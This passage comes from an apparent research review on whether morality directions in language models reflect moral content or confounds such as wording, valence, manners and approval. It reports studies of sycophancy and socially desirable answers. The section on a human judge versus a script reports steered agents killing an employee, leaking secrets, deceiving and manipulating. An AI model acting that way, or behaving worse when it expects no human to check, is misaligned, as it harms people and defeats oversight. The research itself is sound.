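The etiquette pairs vary how polite the behavior is, but not how polite the wording is. Every phrase is a flat description, such as "Avoiding the host when you arrive at a party", with no insults, thanks, hedges or apologies. A model could judge rude acts and cruel acts on one scale and still ignore the tone of the description, or it could respond to tone and judge the two kinds of act on separate scales.

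Manners and morality also never conflict within a phrase. Each phrase describes one act that is better or worse than its partner mainly in manners or mainly in morality, so the pairs include no polite swindler and no rescuer who swears. A single scale for both could still rank these two correctly. If fraud scores −5, rescuing someone scores +5, and manners add or subtract 1, the swindler scores −4 and the rescuer +4. If manners add or subtract 6, the swindler wrongly ranks higher, at +1 to the rescuer's −1. The cosines and the steering results show that both kinds of conduct move a model along nearly the same line, but not how far a serious wrong moves it compared with serious rudeness.

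The gaps can't measure this weight either. Without the cue word, they are almost the same for moral and normative pairs, but they come from probabilities, which can't rise above 1. A model that gives "wrong" a probability near 1 for two acts scores them similarly even if it represents one as far worse. The worst acts in these pairs may also be too mild to compare with fraud.

### Detectors of the word "morally"

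A direction can also respond to a single word. Liga and colleagues searched 14 sparse autoencoders, trained on seven of the models, for features that responded more to the change within a moral pair than to the change within a neutral one. They found 37 to 222 such features in each autoencoder, which a researcher could easily have labelled "moral".

Most of the features responded to the wording of the prompt. The moral prompts had ended in "is morally" and most of the neutral ones in "is typically". When Liga and colleagues swapped these endings in Llama 3.2 1B, the features' average activation rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral phrases and fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral phrases. The features also responded to wording in the new pairs, in all 14 autoencoders. With "morally" at the end, descriptive phrases activated the features 70 to 99 percent as strongly as moral phrases did.

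They then tried other endings. The middle column of the table gives the typical activation of these features on moral phrases in the deeper layers, relative to "is morally". The last column comes from a new search for features that separate moral from normative pairs. It counts the autoencoders in which these outnumbered the features that separate any two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two.

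| Wording around the phrase | Activation of the "moral" features | Autoencoders in which moral pairs stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| ... is morally | 100% | 12 of 14 |
| ... is ethically | 79% | 7 of 14 |
| ... is socially | 50% | 2 of 14 |
| ... is logically | 31% | 0 of 14 |
| Morally speaking, ... is | 18% | 9 of 14 |
| ... is | 16% | 3 of 14 |

"Morally speaking" at the start hardly activates the original features, so they need a suitable word at the position where the researchers read them. The separation of moral from normative pairs, however, appears wherever the moral word stands. The word may bring out a real moral distinction, or it may just fit moral phrases better than it fits others. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The word "socially", which fits etiquette, set the etiquette pairs apart in five autoencoders, and no other wording the researchers compared did so in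 any.

The autoencoders also reproduce the difference between the two versions of a pair very poorly, so they are weak evidence about what the models lack. But a morality direction computed from prompts with a moral word in only one version of each pair may still mostly reflect that word.

The same problem arises outside morality. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that distinguish step-by-step reasoning from other text, and none passed all the tests. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the features activated when a few of the tokens most associated with each feature were inserted into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

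Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified case. Reasoning takes many forms, so it is spread across many weak directions in the model's activations, while a recurring word such as "wait" always produces the same strong signal. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every feature it uses, so it keeps the strong signal and drops most of the weak ones. By the same argument, it would keep a feature for the word "morally" and drop most of the signals of wrongdoing, which also takes many forms.

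The problem depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains autoencoders on whole chunks of text instead of single tokens and tests them on relations such as backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another. With the verbal cues removed, a chunk-level feature still detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages, compared with under 5 percent for both token-level methods. This result suggests that features can represent more than a cue word, but nobody has yet repeated the test with moral content.

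Automatic labels are another source of error. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the model 54 moral prompts and used a tool that describes in words what each active neuron responds to. Only about 5 percent of the neurons it listed had descriptions related to ethics. Some of the most prominent descriptions were about the setting, such as levers in versions of the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person to save five. But they did not change any neuron's activity, so their results don't show which neurons affected the verdicts. A neuron labeled as responding to levers could still help the model work out who dies.

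### What is specific to morality

The models that Liga and colleagues studied can usually identify which standard applies. Given five worked examples and the phrase "... is a matter of", they put the most probability on the right standard 81 to 92 percent of the time (chance is 20 percent). Without examples, they did so 54 to 76 percent of the time. They were slightly less accurate on etiquette (84 percent) than on morality (88 percent), and they mostly confused etiquette with aesthetics.

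Information that distinguishes moral from normative phrases is also present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Liga and colleagues tested the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters using a Jacobian lens, which estimates what a model is likely to write from a middle layer by treating the remaining layers as linear. The lens separated the two kinds of phrases almost perfectly at its best layer, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, in prompts that ended in a plain "is".

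The lens also provides a direction that favours moral words, such as "morality", over words for other standards. Removing this direction, or exchanging it for the direction of safety words, reduced the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models. The preference fell by about half as much or not at all for normative pairs, and hardly changed for descriptive pairs. This is the clearest sign of a moral contribution to the verdict. Unpleasant examples explain this effect less easily than they explain the effect of the category direction, because the lens direction comes from the names of the standards rather than from the pairs. But the effect is small, and with "morally" in the prompt it was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

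The main pairs differ in topic as well as in standard, so a direction could separate them by detecting children, theft or parties. To control for this, Liga and colleagues wrote 35 twin pairs, each with two versions of a scenario that differ in who bears the consequences. In one pair, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in the first version and without fastening their own in the second. The first is a moral matter and the second mainly a prudential one. Their classifier, trained on the main pairs, gave the moral version the higher moral score in about 90 percent of the twin pairs, so it had learned more than topics.

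The verdicts sometimes followed the same distinction. Liga and colleagues compared the gaps for the 23 twins whose members had both passed the language models' checks. The gap was larger for the moral member in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and smaller in none. The models often weigh harm to others more heavily than the same harm to oneself, as most people do.

Tests on the twins also showed that a few hundred neurons that had looked specific to morality responded mainly to the kind of situation, such as a drive without a seatbelt, regardless of who was at risk. In four Llama models, replacing these neurons' activity with its average had weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9 percent and left other verdicts almost unchanged. But on the twins in Llama 3.2 1B, the same intervention weakened the verdict on the moral member by 5.9 percent and on the prudential member by 5.4 percent. Only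 the two 8B Llama models showed a larger gap, with the verdict on the moral member weakening by one or two percentage points more.

Even the twins only partly control for valence, since a child in danger is more upsetting to read about than a careless adult, and nobody rated the two versions for pleasantness. They also don't cover manners, because each moral item is paired with a prudential one or, in five cases, an epistemic one. A twin for etiquette would keep the rude act the same and change only whether it hurts anyone. For example, a guest could walk past her host without speaking, and the host could either never notice or have waited all evening to talk to her.

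## Does a morality direction track what people approve of?

Social approval of an act can change while the act and its effects stay the same. For example, if a guest walks past her host without a word and the host never notices, the other guests may still think less of her. This should make approval fairly easy to separate from morality in an experiment, but nobody appears to have published a test that varies the two independently and measures how a morality direction responds. The existing evidence is indirect and mostly concerns the answers models give.

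### Representing approval and seeking it

A model could have a direction that represents approval and separates popular acts from unpopular ones. This direction could confound a morality direction, just as valence can. A model could also give answers that people approve of, whatever its activations contain. For example, it might call a whistleblower selfless because its training rewarded charitable answers. A model could also behave better when a prompt says that a person will judge the result.

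Each of these can occur without the others. A model can represent that a village disapproves of divorce and still give a verdict on divorce that doesn't depend on that disapproval. And if training for approved answers affects only the last step, where the model picks its words, a morality direction read from an earlier step could be unaffected by approval.

### Answers that make a good impression

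Psychologists call the habit of giving answers that make a good impression socially desirable responding. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured it in nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented people with assigned personalities and rated 60 statements about each one, covering five personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. It did this once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make the best possible impression.

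For each model and trait, the effect size is the average change between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the 50 people. All 45 effects were in the desirable direction and statistically significant. This effect size depends on how consistent the change is as well as how large it is. An average rise of about 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an effect size of about 2, even though the change is small.

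Okada and colleagues then arranged the same statements in 30 pairs. The statements in each pair were about different traits but were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. When the models had to choose the statement that fitted better, only 4 of the 45 effects remained significant. For most models, the answers still correlated at 0.5 or more with the assigned personalities.

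So the models can identify the answers people approve of and produce them on request. The experiment doesn't show that they do so without being asked. Its matched pairs would be a useful template for contrast sets, in which researchers could pair each good deed with a bad one that people approve of equally.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for the same tendency without asking the models to make a good impression. Three models answered questions from a 2020 American election survey as 5,441 simulated respondents. Nine questions had an answer that counted as socially desirable, such as more public spending to help people pay for health insurance. The models leaned toward the desirable answer more than the real respondents did, by an average of 0.224 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.117 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1 mini.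 On a question with unordered answers, a gap of 0.2 means the desirable answer's share was 20 percentage points higher than among the real respondents.

Rewording the questions more neutrally and asking what "this respondent" would think brought two of the models closer to the real answers on average, though the improvement varied by question. Promising that nobody would judge the answers, a standard technique in surveys of people, moved GPT-4.1 mini further from the real answers. However, the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a political slant could produce much of the same pattern.

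Survey researchers also get around socially desirable responding by describing a person by several attributes at once, which hides the purpose of the question. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave such descriptions to eleven models and to roughly 500 people for each of four surveys. German respondents were less willing to be socially close to Muslims and to people from mostly Muslim countries. Some models showed the opposite pattern, rating people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. The tendency to favour marginalised groups was strongest in instruction-tuned models. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming such a group triggers approved answers learned in later training.

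Equal ratings of Syrians and Poles would reveal little about whether a model follows fairness or social approval, because equal treatment is both fair and widely approved of. Rating Syrians higher is more informative, since fairness doesn't call for it. The models still showed negative biases on less explicit tests. Models' descriptions of themselves can be just as poor a guide to their behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), self-ratings of guardedness correlated at −0.14 with people's judgments of how guarded the models were.

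### What a model attributes to a whistleblower

A model might already represent the approved content of an answer, or it might add that content as it answers. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared these possibilities in one scenario. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model then rates 12 statements about his motives on a scale from 1 to 6, with three statements each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

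Gemma 4 12B, the model examined internally, rated Dr Bauer more favorably than human participants did. When he reported the fraud, it rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than they did. Across the conditions, it rated his wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower. Four Claude models and five models from an earlier study also rated his concern for others higher and his malice lower than people did.

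To read the motives from the model's internal activations, Wu and Shi trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach or a landlord about something. Each event has four versions with the same background and act, followed by a sentence giving a different reason for the act, so a probe can't identify the motive from the act alone. They applied the probes at the token just before the model gives its rating, so both readings come from the same run.

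Both readings then go on a common scale, where 1 is the average for event texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for those that state its opposite. The opposite of duty is the wish to harm, and the opposite of concern for others is self-interest. Suppose the model's average duty rating is 5 for texts that state duty and 2.5 for texts that state the wish to harm. A duty rating of 5.5 for Dr Bauer then becomes (5.5 − 2.5) / (5 − 2.5) = 1.2. A value above 1 means that the model rates him higher on duty than it rates people, on average, when the text says they act from duty.

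| Motive | Told the compliance office: internal reading | Told the compliance office: rating | Told the authorities: internal reading | Told the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

In a preregistered comparison with 200 new simulated respondents per condition, Wu and Shi found that the ratings clearly exceeded the internal readings for duty and for concern for others. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the differences were small and not statistically significant. The model doesn't rate duty above the internal reading for everyone. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, its duty rating was below the internal reading (−0.28 against 0.10).

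### Would the probes have detected malice?

A low internal reading is informative only if the probe responds when the motive is present. When the scenario stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading for malice rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. Adding a sentence that gave him a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The probe therefore responds to implied malice as well as stated malice.

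Gemma's completions fit this result. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of human answers, depending on the condition, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1 percent of Gemma's completions. When the story included a grudge, between 55 and 93 percent of Gemma's completions mentioned such a wish. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, at most 7 percent did.

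The probe for self-interest did less well. Adding a sentence that made the two physicians rivals for a position raised the model's self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03, so the model evidently used information that the probe missed. The same could be true of duty and concern for others, because the probes were trained on motives stated outright, while Dr Bauer's motives are only implied. The model might therefore represent some of the surplus virtue in a form that the probes don't detect. Wu and Shi accept that a reading near zero doesn't rule out other information about the motive.

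They also steered the model at the answer token, using the difference of means between texts stating a motive and texts stating its opposite. Adding 88 percent of this difference for the wish to harm, or 92 percent for self-interest, brought that motive's rating to the human level. For concern for others, subtracting only 27 percent was enough to reach the human level. The rating for duty hardly changed up to 80 percent and then fell steeply. By then, the rating for concern for others was far below the human one.

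No single shift reproduced the human pattern, because each one also changed the ratings for other motives. Steering toward malice raised the ratings for self-interest, and Wu and Shi conclude that the shifts changed ratings according to valence. But steering toward malice also raised the ratings for concern for others, and steering away from concern for others lowered the ratings for malice. Valence would have had the opposite effect in both cases. A general push toward higher or lower numbers would better explain these two results, since Wu and Shi steered at the token that produces the number.

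If some of the virtue appears only in the model's reports, reading activations is better than asking the model what it thinks of someone. Reading activations doesn't remove every charitable bias, though, because the probed representation also held little malice. Training for approved answers may not be the cause, since the internal reading for malice was no higher in the version of Gemma without instruction tuning. However, the probe passed the researchers' checks in only two of that model's layers.

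All the internal readings of Dr Bauer come from one scenario and one model, and because he is fictional, he has no true motives to check either reading against. The probes also measure motives rather than the goodness of the act. Wu and Shi never varied whether Dr Bauer's colleagues approved of what he did, so their experiment can't show whether a morality direction would have followed the colleagues' opinion.

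### A human judge or a script

In 2026, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B along a direction for who will judge its answer. They computed this direction from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a person would evaluate it.

In one test, the model acts as an agent that can cause an employee's death. It did so less often when steered toward the human judge and more often when steered toward the script. The same was true of leaking company secrets. In text adventure games, steering toward the script increased killing, physical harm and the pursuit of power. When a vampire attacked with a sword, the model steered toward the script shot it, while the model steered toward the human judge used supernatural charm. Steering toward the script also made answers to open-ended personality questions more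 Machiavellian and less agreeable.

The human side was not better in every respect. It brought more deception and manipulation in the games, and behaviour in a blackmail test improved slightly on the script side instead. One of the researchers guessed that this is because a model can manipulate a person but not a script. If so, the direction has more to do with handling an audience than with moral goodness. The researchers consider the findings sound but are unsure what they mean. They favour the explanation that the model adopts different personas in different contexts, but grant that it may partly be inferring which behaviour a given judge would reward.

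The prompts also vary both who judges an answer and what the judge rewards, because the script checks whether the answer is correct and the person rates how good it is. A reader of the work separated the two with a smaller set of 48 tasks. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with a direction for who judges, 0.76 with a direction for what the judge rewards, and only 0.02 with a direction from ethical to ruthless. The reader then removed what the first two directions shared and steered with each alone. The table gives the share of runs in which the model killed the employee, at the stronger of two settings.

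| Vector | Subtracted (human or quality side) | Added (script or correctness side) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 84% |
| Who judges | 32% | 74% |
| What the judge rewards | 22% | 92% |
| Random | 54% | 36% |

At a third of this strength, the vector for who judges made no difference, with 72 percent in both directions. Neither direction of the random vector represents a human judge, yet the two differed by 18 points here and by 46 points in the test of leaking secrets. One random vector is not enough to show how much of the other effects comes from disturbing the model. The original researchers also tried a vector that contrasts a human judge with no mention of a judge. Steering toward the human still reduced harmful choices, but steering away from the human did not increase them. The increase therefore seems to come from the script rather than from the absence of a human judge.

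Evidence from prompts that only mention an observer is weaker. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious. Their vocabulary became 24.9 percent more varied over a debate when they were told that university researchers were evaluating them, and 22.2 percent more varied when they were told that the evaluator was an automated auditor. This difference is small, with 20 debates per condition, and it concerns vocabulary rather than conduct.

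### When other people endorse an answer

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, varied approval and correctness independently, but studied only models' answers. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. On factual questions, the strongest prompts corrected 40 percent of wrong answers and overturned 32 percent of right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37 percent. Endorsement seems to sway moral answers regardless of which answer is right.

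The experiment shows that endorsement often changes moral answers, but it can't show that models ignore whether the endorsed answer is right. Before any endorsement, the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The questions came from ETHICS, and even the much older MoralDirection had done far better than guessing on one set of ETHICS pairs, so the labels or the question format may be at fault. If the labels are unrelated to a model's judgments, the answers they mark right and wrong will be equally easy to overturn, even if the model can tell good endorsements from bad ones.

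Models' moral judgments also vary with their audience. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models judged people's accounts of their own conflicts. When replying directly to the person, the models switched from blaming that person to clearing them more often than the reverse. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), the more capable models resisted a majority on moral questions but gave in to a unanimous group.

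Approval may not have a single direction in a model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that flattery and agreement within a group shift a model's activations along different directions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) likewise separates agreeing with a user from praising the user. Crowd labels also record approval, and crowds reward more than good conduct. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) found that in 11 million Reddit posts, clearer writing raised the odds of a high score by about 40 percent per standard deviation, while toxicity lowered them by only about 5 percent.

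### A fixed probe and a changing audience

The closest thing to a test of this question on a morality direction varies the viewpoint the model adopts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained morality probes on Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, using uncontroversial pairs such as telling a supervisor that you are sick versus lying about it. They then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes to 300 actions on contested topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions.

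For actions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the kind of probe. The probes were the same for both personas, so the persona must have changed the activations. Accuracy on uncontroversial actions stayed high under both personas.

A morality direction can therefore follow the verdicts of whichever group the model is simulating. It could be tracking the group's approval or what the persona sincerely considers right, and the experiment can't separate these because it changes both together. The probes also read the last token before the reply, so they may partly detect the answer the persona is about to give.

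Models can distinguish rightness from some related social judgments when prompted to. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested models on whether someone should report a crime committed by a person close to them. The models judged reporting to be right more than 90 percent of the time but predicted that people would report only about half the time. However, predicted behavior is closer to convention than to approval.

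Asking a model directly about social acceptability hardly changes which components it uses. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, the ten attention heads chosen for their effect on moral judgments favoured moral pairs over other normative pairs by a ratio of 1.12 when the prompt used "morally" and 1.08 when it used "socially". As with manners, shared heads don't show whether the directions are the same.

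A crossed case could use the nurse who discovers her colleagues' dosing errors. She either reports or hides them, on a ward that either admires or shuns people who report mistakes. The description of the ward has to come before her decision so that it can affect the activations at the words for the act. Careful judges should rate reporting as right on both wards, and a direction that doesn't track approval should score it about equally on both. A ward that shuns people is also unpleasant to read about, so the researchers would need another version with an equally unpleasant detail that involves nobody's opinion, such as a burst pipe.

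## What moral content survives the controls?

Nobody has run the nurse experiment, or any other test that controls for tone, manners, custom and approval at once. Four papers from 2026 each control for one or two of these at a time. They provide some of the best evidence that morality directions encode more than word choice or manners, but most of their tests do not control for valence.

### The same verb with a different verdict

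A probe trained on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" can succeed by recognising the word "betrayed". In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is which words a sentence contains, sorted such pairs with 86 percent accuracy. Probes on the activations of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, reached about 95 percent, so most of that accuracy can be achieved without understanding the sentence.

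To make single words less useful, Reblitz-Richardson compiled by hand 200 pairs of sentences that share the action verb and differ in only a few other words. A blocklist kept out 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder" and "torture". There are four types of pair, with 50 of each.

| What differs | Example (better or worse) | Bag-of-words accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Lying to one's parents to protect or humiliate a brother | 64% |
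| Target | Giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger | 59% |
| Consequence | Keeping a secret to keep a sister safe or hurt | 61% |
| Role | A judge accepting a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner | 57% |

A linear probe on the fully trained model classified unseen pairs with 85.8 percent accuracy at its best layer. Within each type, it beat the bag-of-words classifier by 20 to 28 percentage points, and the margin was largest for the role pairs.

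Reblitz-Richardson then trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. The probe averaged 84.8 percent, ranging from 80 to 91 percent across the four types, while the bag-of-words classifier fell to 59.8 percent. The probe must therefore respond to something the types have in common other than particular words.

In published snapshots from the model's training, transfer to the unseen type started near chance, at 55 percent, and levelled off at about 82 percent after 9,000 training steps. Probes for sentiment passed 70 percent accuracy at step 2,000, and probes for the same-verb pairs did so at step 5,000. Reblitz-Richardson points out that this order follows how easily single words separate each dataset. The delay may therefore only reflect harder sentences, and it does not establish that the same-verb probes detect something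 other than sentiment.

### Pleasant words and pleasant outcomes

The bag-of-words classifier is a poor baseline for valence. It treats "protect", "safe" and "welcome" as unrelated symbols, so nothing it learns about one helps with the others. A language model's activations for these words are probably similar in some way, partly because all three are pleasant. The probe's input is also the average activation over the whole sentence, including the changed word. A probe that only detects pleasant words could therefore transfer between types where the bag-of-words classifier fails.

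The paper prints eight sample pairs, two of each type. In six of them, the better version also has the more pleasant wording, such as "welcome" against "unwelcome" or "innocent" against "guilty". In the two target pairs, the better version is the less pleasant one, with "hungry" against "wealthy" and a shivering child against a bored heir. If the other target pairs resemble these, a probe that was trained on the other types and relied on pleasant wording should rank most target pairs backwards. Yet accuracy was at least 80 percent on every unseen type.

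This is good evidence against word-level pleasantness only if the probe's wrong answers were scored as wrong. When a bag-of-words classifier is wrong more often than right, Reblitz-Richardson scores it as if its answers were reversed, but does not state whether the same rule applies to the probe's transfer scores. If it does, a probe that ranked 80 percent of the target pairs backwards would get the same score as one that ranked 80 percent correctly.

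Even if the scoring is sound, the valence of the events could explain the result. In all eight samples, the context that improves the moral verdict also makes the story more pleasant. Feeding a hungry stranger makes a happier story than giving bread to a wealthy one, and a brother fares better when he is protected than when he is humiliated. Some labels are also doubtful. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger isn't wrong, and a judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner may still be taking a bribe. The paper reports no ratings from other people that could settle such cases.

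The same format could separate valence from the moral verdict. "He frightened the boy to get him off the thin ice" and "He frightened the boy to amuse his friends" share a verb, but the better act involves danger and the worse one amusement. Pairs like these would show whether the probe tracks the moral verdict or the valence.

### What six kinds of moral concern share

The six moral directions in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, by the same author, have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.26, against 0.013 for the matched non-moral directions. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.20 to 0.24. Whether this shows that the component they share is moral depends on which non-moral concepts were used for comparison.

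Those concepts were sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Only sentiment concerns valence (pleasantness), so none of the 15 possible pairs contains two concepts that both involve it. The average cosine could therefore be close to zero even if valence were the strongest direction in the model, so the comparison can't rule out valence, or evaluation in general.

If each of the six directions has the same cosine, *r*, with a valence vector, and their remaining parts are at right angles to one another, then the cosine between any two directions is *r*². Setting *r*² to 0.26 gives an *r* of 0.51, so valence could produce the entire shared component if it made up about a quarter of each direction's squared length. That amount is not implausible, since sentences that include betrayals and cruelty will be more unpleasant as a set than greetings.

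The paper also recomputed the directions from 30 vignettes that psychologists had validated, five for each concern. In OLMo-2 7B, the average cosine rose to between 0.42 and 0.62. But this version compared all the vignettes with a single neutral baseline, which inflates the cosine even for non-moral concepts. The replication therefore adds little evidence of a specifically moral component.

A direction depends considerably on the texts used to compute it. Directions for the same concern from the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Within the original dataset, directions for different concerns averaged 0.41 by the same method, although the single baseline inflates that figure. A "care" direction resembled the "fairness" direction from its own dataset more than the "care" direction from the other. Some of the mismatch is noise from using only five vignettes per concern.

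### What valence can't explain about dilemmas

The paper's dilemma experiment is better evidence against a pure valence reading. It uses 300 short scenarios in which two concerns conflict, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

For each pair of concerns, a new probe learned to separate dilemmas involving both from neutral sentences. The plane spanned by the directions for those two concerns contained 9.1 percent of the squared length of the probe's direction, averaged over all layers. Planes spanned by the directions for two concerns that the dilemma does not involve contained 3.9 percent.

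If valence is equally strong in all six concerns, it adds about the same amount to both figures, so it can't explain the 5.2-percentage-point difference between them. The difference must then come from something specific to each concern. That might still be subject matter, because dilemmas about care mention patients and pain, and the simpler sentences about care may too. The effect is also small, and more than 90 percent of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane.

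These probes separate moral subject matter from neutral text, and none of them compares a right act with a wrong one. The dilemma result is therefore evidence that models distinguish kinds of moral concern, but it doesn't show how they represent rightness. Similarly, the result from 14 models is evidence that they distinguish moral standards from other standards.

### Breaches of convention as the comparison

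Yu and colleagues contrast violations of each moral concern with breaches of social norms, so their directions can't simply represent that somebody broke a rule.

Yu and colleagues tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, posts about each concern scored only slightly higher than comparison posts at the best layer. For authority, the best-separated concern, a random labelled post outscored a random comparison post about 61 percent of the time in the median model. For loyalty, the figure was 56 percent. These figures also overstate the separation, because Yu and colleagues chose each layer using the same posts, after discarding layers that ranked the two groups in the wrong order. They discarded a third of all layers on average in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 percent in the instruction-tuned version.

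It is also unclear whether this test controlled for convention, because the paper describes the comparison posts as social-norm posts in some places and as non-moral posts in others. If those posts were not about social norms, only the original vignettes contrast morality with convention.

### An automatic score for sentiment

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the vignettes differed in sentiment, using VADER, a program designed for social media posts. It looks up each word in a list of words that people have rated as positive or negative, adjusts for features such as negation and emphasis, and combines the results into a score from −1 to 1.

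| Vignettes about | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Fairness | +0.04 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty | +0.21 | 0.31 |
| Authority | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| Sanctity | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Social norms | +0.01 | 0.13 |

The moral vignettes are not consistently more negative than the social-norm vignettes, so Yu and colleagues conclude that their directions probably don't reflect a single shared direction of negative valence. This is a fair conclusion about the sentiment of the words, but the sentiment scores are a poor measure of how unpleasant the events are. The loyalty vignettes, for example, describe disloyal acts but have the most positive average score.

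For example, in one of the care vignettes, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. VADER counts "laughing" as a positive word, but most readers would find the scene painful. Cruelty often involves somebody enjoying themselves, so a word list can rate it as neutral or even positive. The directions come from the activations of language models, which are far better than a word list at detecting that the scene is unpleasant.

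Emotional intensity is another possible confound. The standard deviations of the sentiment scores are 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the moral vignettes as for the social-norm vignettes, so the moral vignettes use more emotional words, both positive and negative. A direction could track this intensity even if the average sentiment were identical.

Human ratings of how pleasant the vignettes were to read would have been a better check, but Yu and colleagues did not collect any. They had already recruited 39 people to rate how wrong the acts were, in order to compare the original vignettes with ones that a language model had written. The two kinds received similar ratings (3.45 and 3.31 out of 5).

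### Steering toward a concern

Yu and colleagues then added each direction to a model's activations while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, there was at least one layer at which stronger steering steadily raised the model's rating of that concern.

Adding the care direction made models endorse care more strongly, even though the direction points from mere breaches of manners toward acts of cruelty. If the direction consisted mostly of unpleasantness, we would expect adding it to make models endorse kindness less. Instead, it seems to give harm and suffering more influence on the answers.

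The questionnaire results could come from a vector that makes the model agree more with every statement, because Yu and colleagues report only the rating for the concern they steered toward. They also don't compare the result with a random direction.

Their follow-up experiment controls for a general tendency to agree. They computed a direction from authority violations to care violations and scored each answer on a second questionnaire relative to the model's average answer. If the direction distinguishes care from authority, adding it should raise benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four scores and two combined scores, the shift had the expected sign in 76 percent of 84 cases. The results varied widely between models. All six scores moved as expected in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and none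 did in its base version.

In most models, the direction contains information about which moral concern is at stake, which is more specific than a general sense of good and bad. This does not rule out valence as an explanation, because benevolence also sounds warmer than conformity.

### From English to Chinese

Another way to rule out vocabulary as the explanation is to change the language. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese examples around words from dictionaries of moral terms. The examples come in pairs with the same beginning, where one ends in a virtue and the other in a vice. In one pair, the narrator is at an animal shelter and either shows compassion by volunteering or shows apathy by ignoring the animals.

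Researchers used activations from Llama 3.1 8B to train ten probes in English and ten in Chinese. Each set had one probe for the virtue and one for the vice in each of five moral concerns, and each probe had to separate its own class from a mixture of the other nine. The researchers then applied each language's probes to text in the other.

A probe that works in both English and Chinese can't depend on spelling, idioms or grammar specific to one of them. It can still depend on anything both languages express, including whether something is pleasant or horrible. The sentiment directions that Lyngbaek and colleagues computed likewise carried over between Facebook posts and 19th-century Danish hymns.

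Suppose a probe for betrayal detects only valence, so it accepts any unpleasant text. It accepts every example of betrayal. Of the other nine classes, it correctly rejects the five virtues and wrongly accepts the four other vices. If the test contains equal numbers of betrayals and other examples, the probe is right on 100 percent of the betrayals and 56 percent of the other examples, or 78 percent overall. Transfer accuracy would have to be clearly higher than this to show that a probe detects more than valence.

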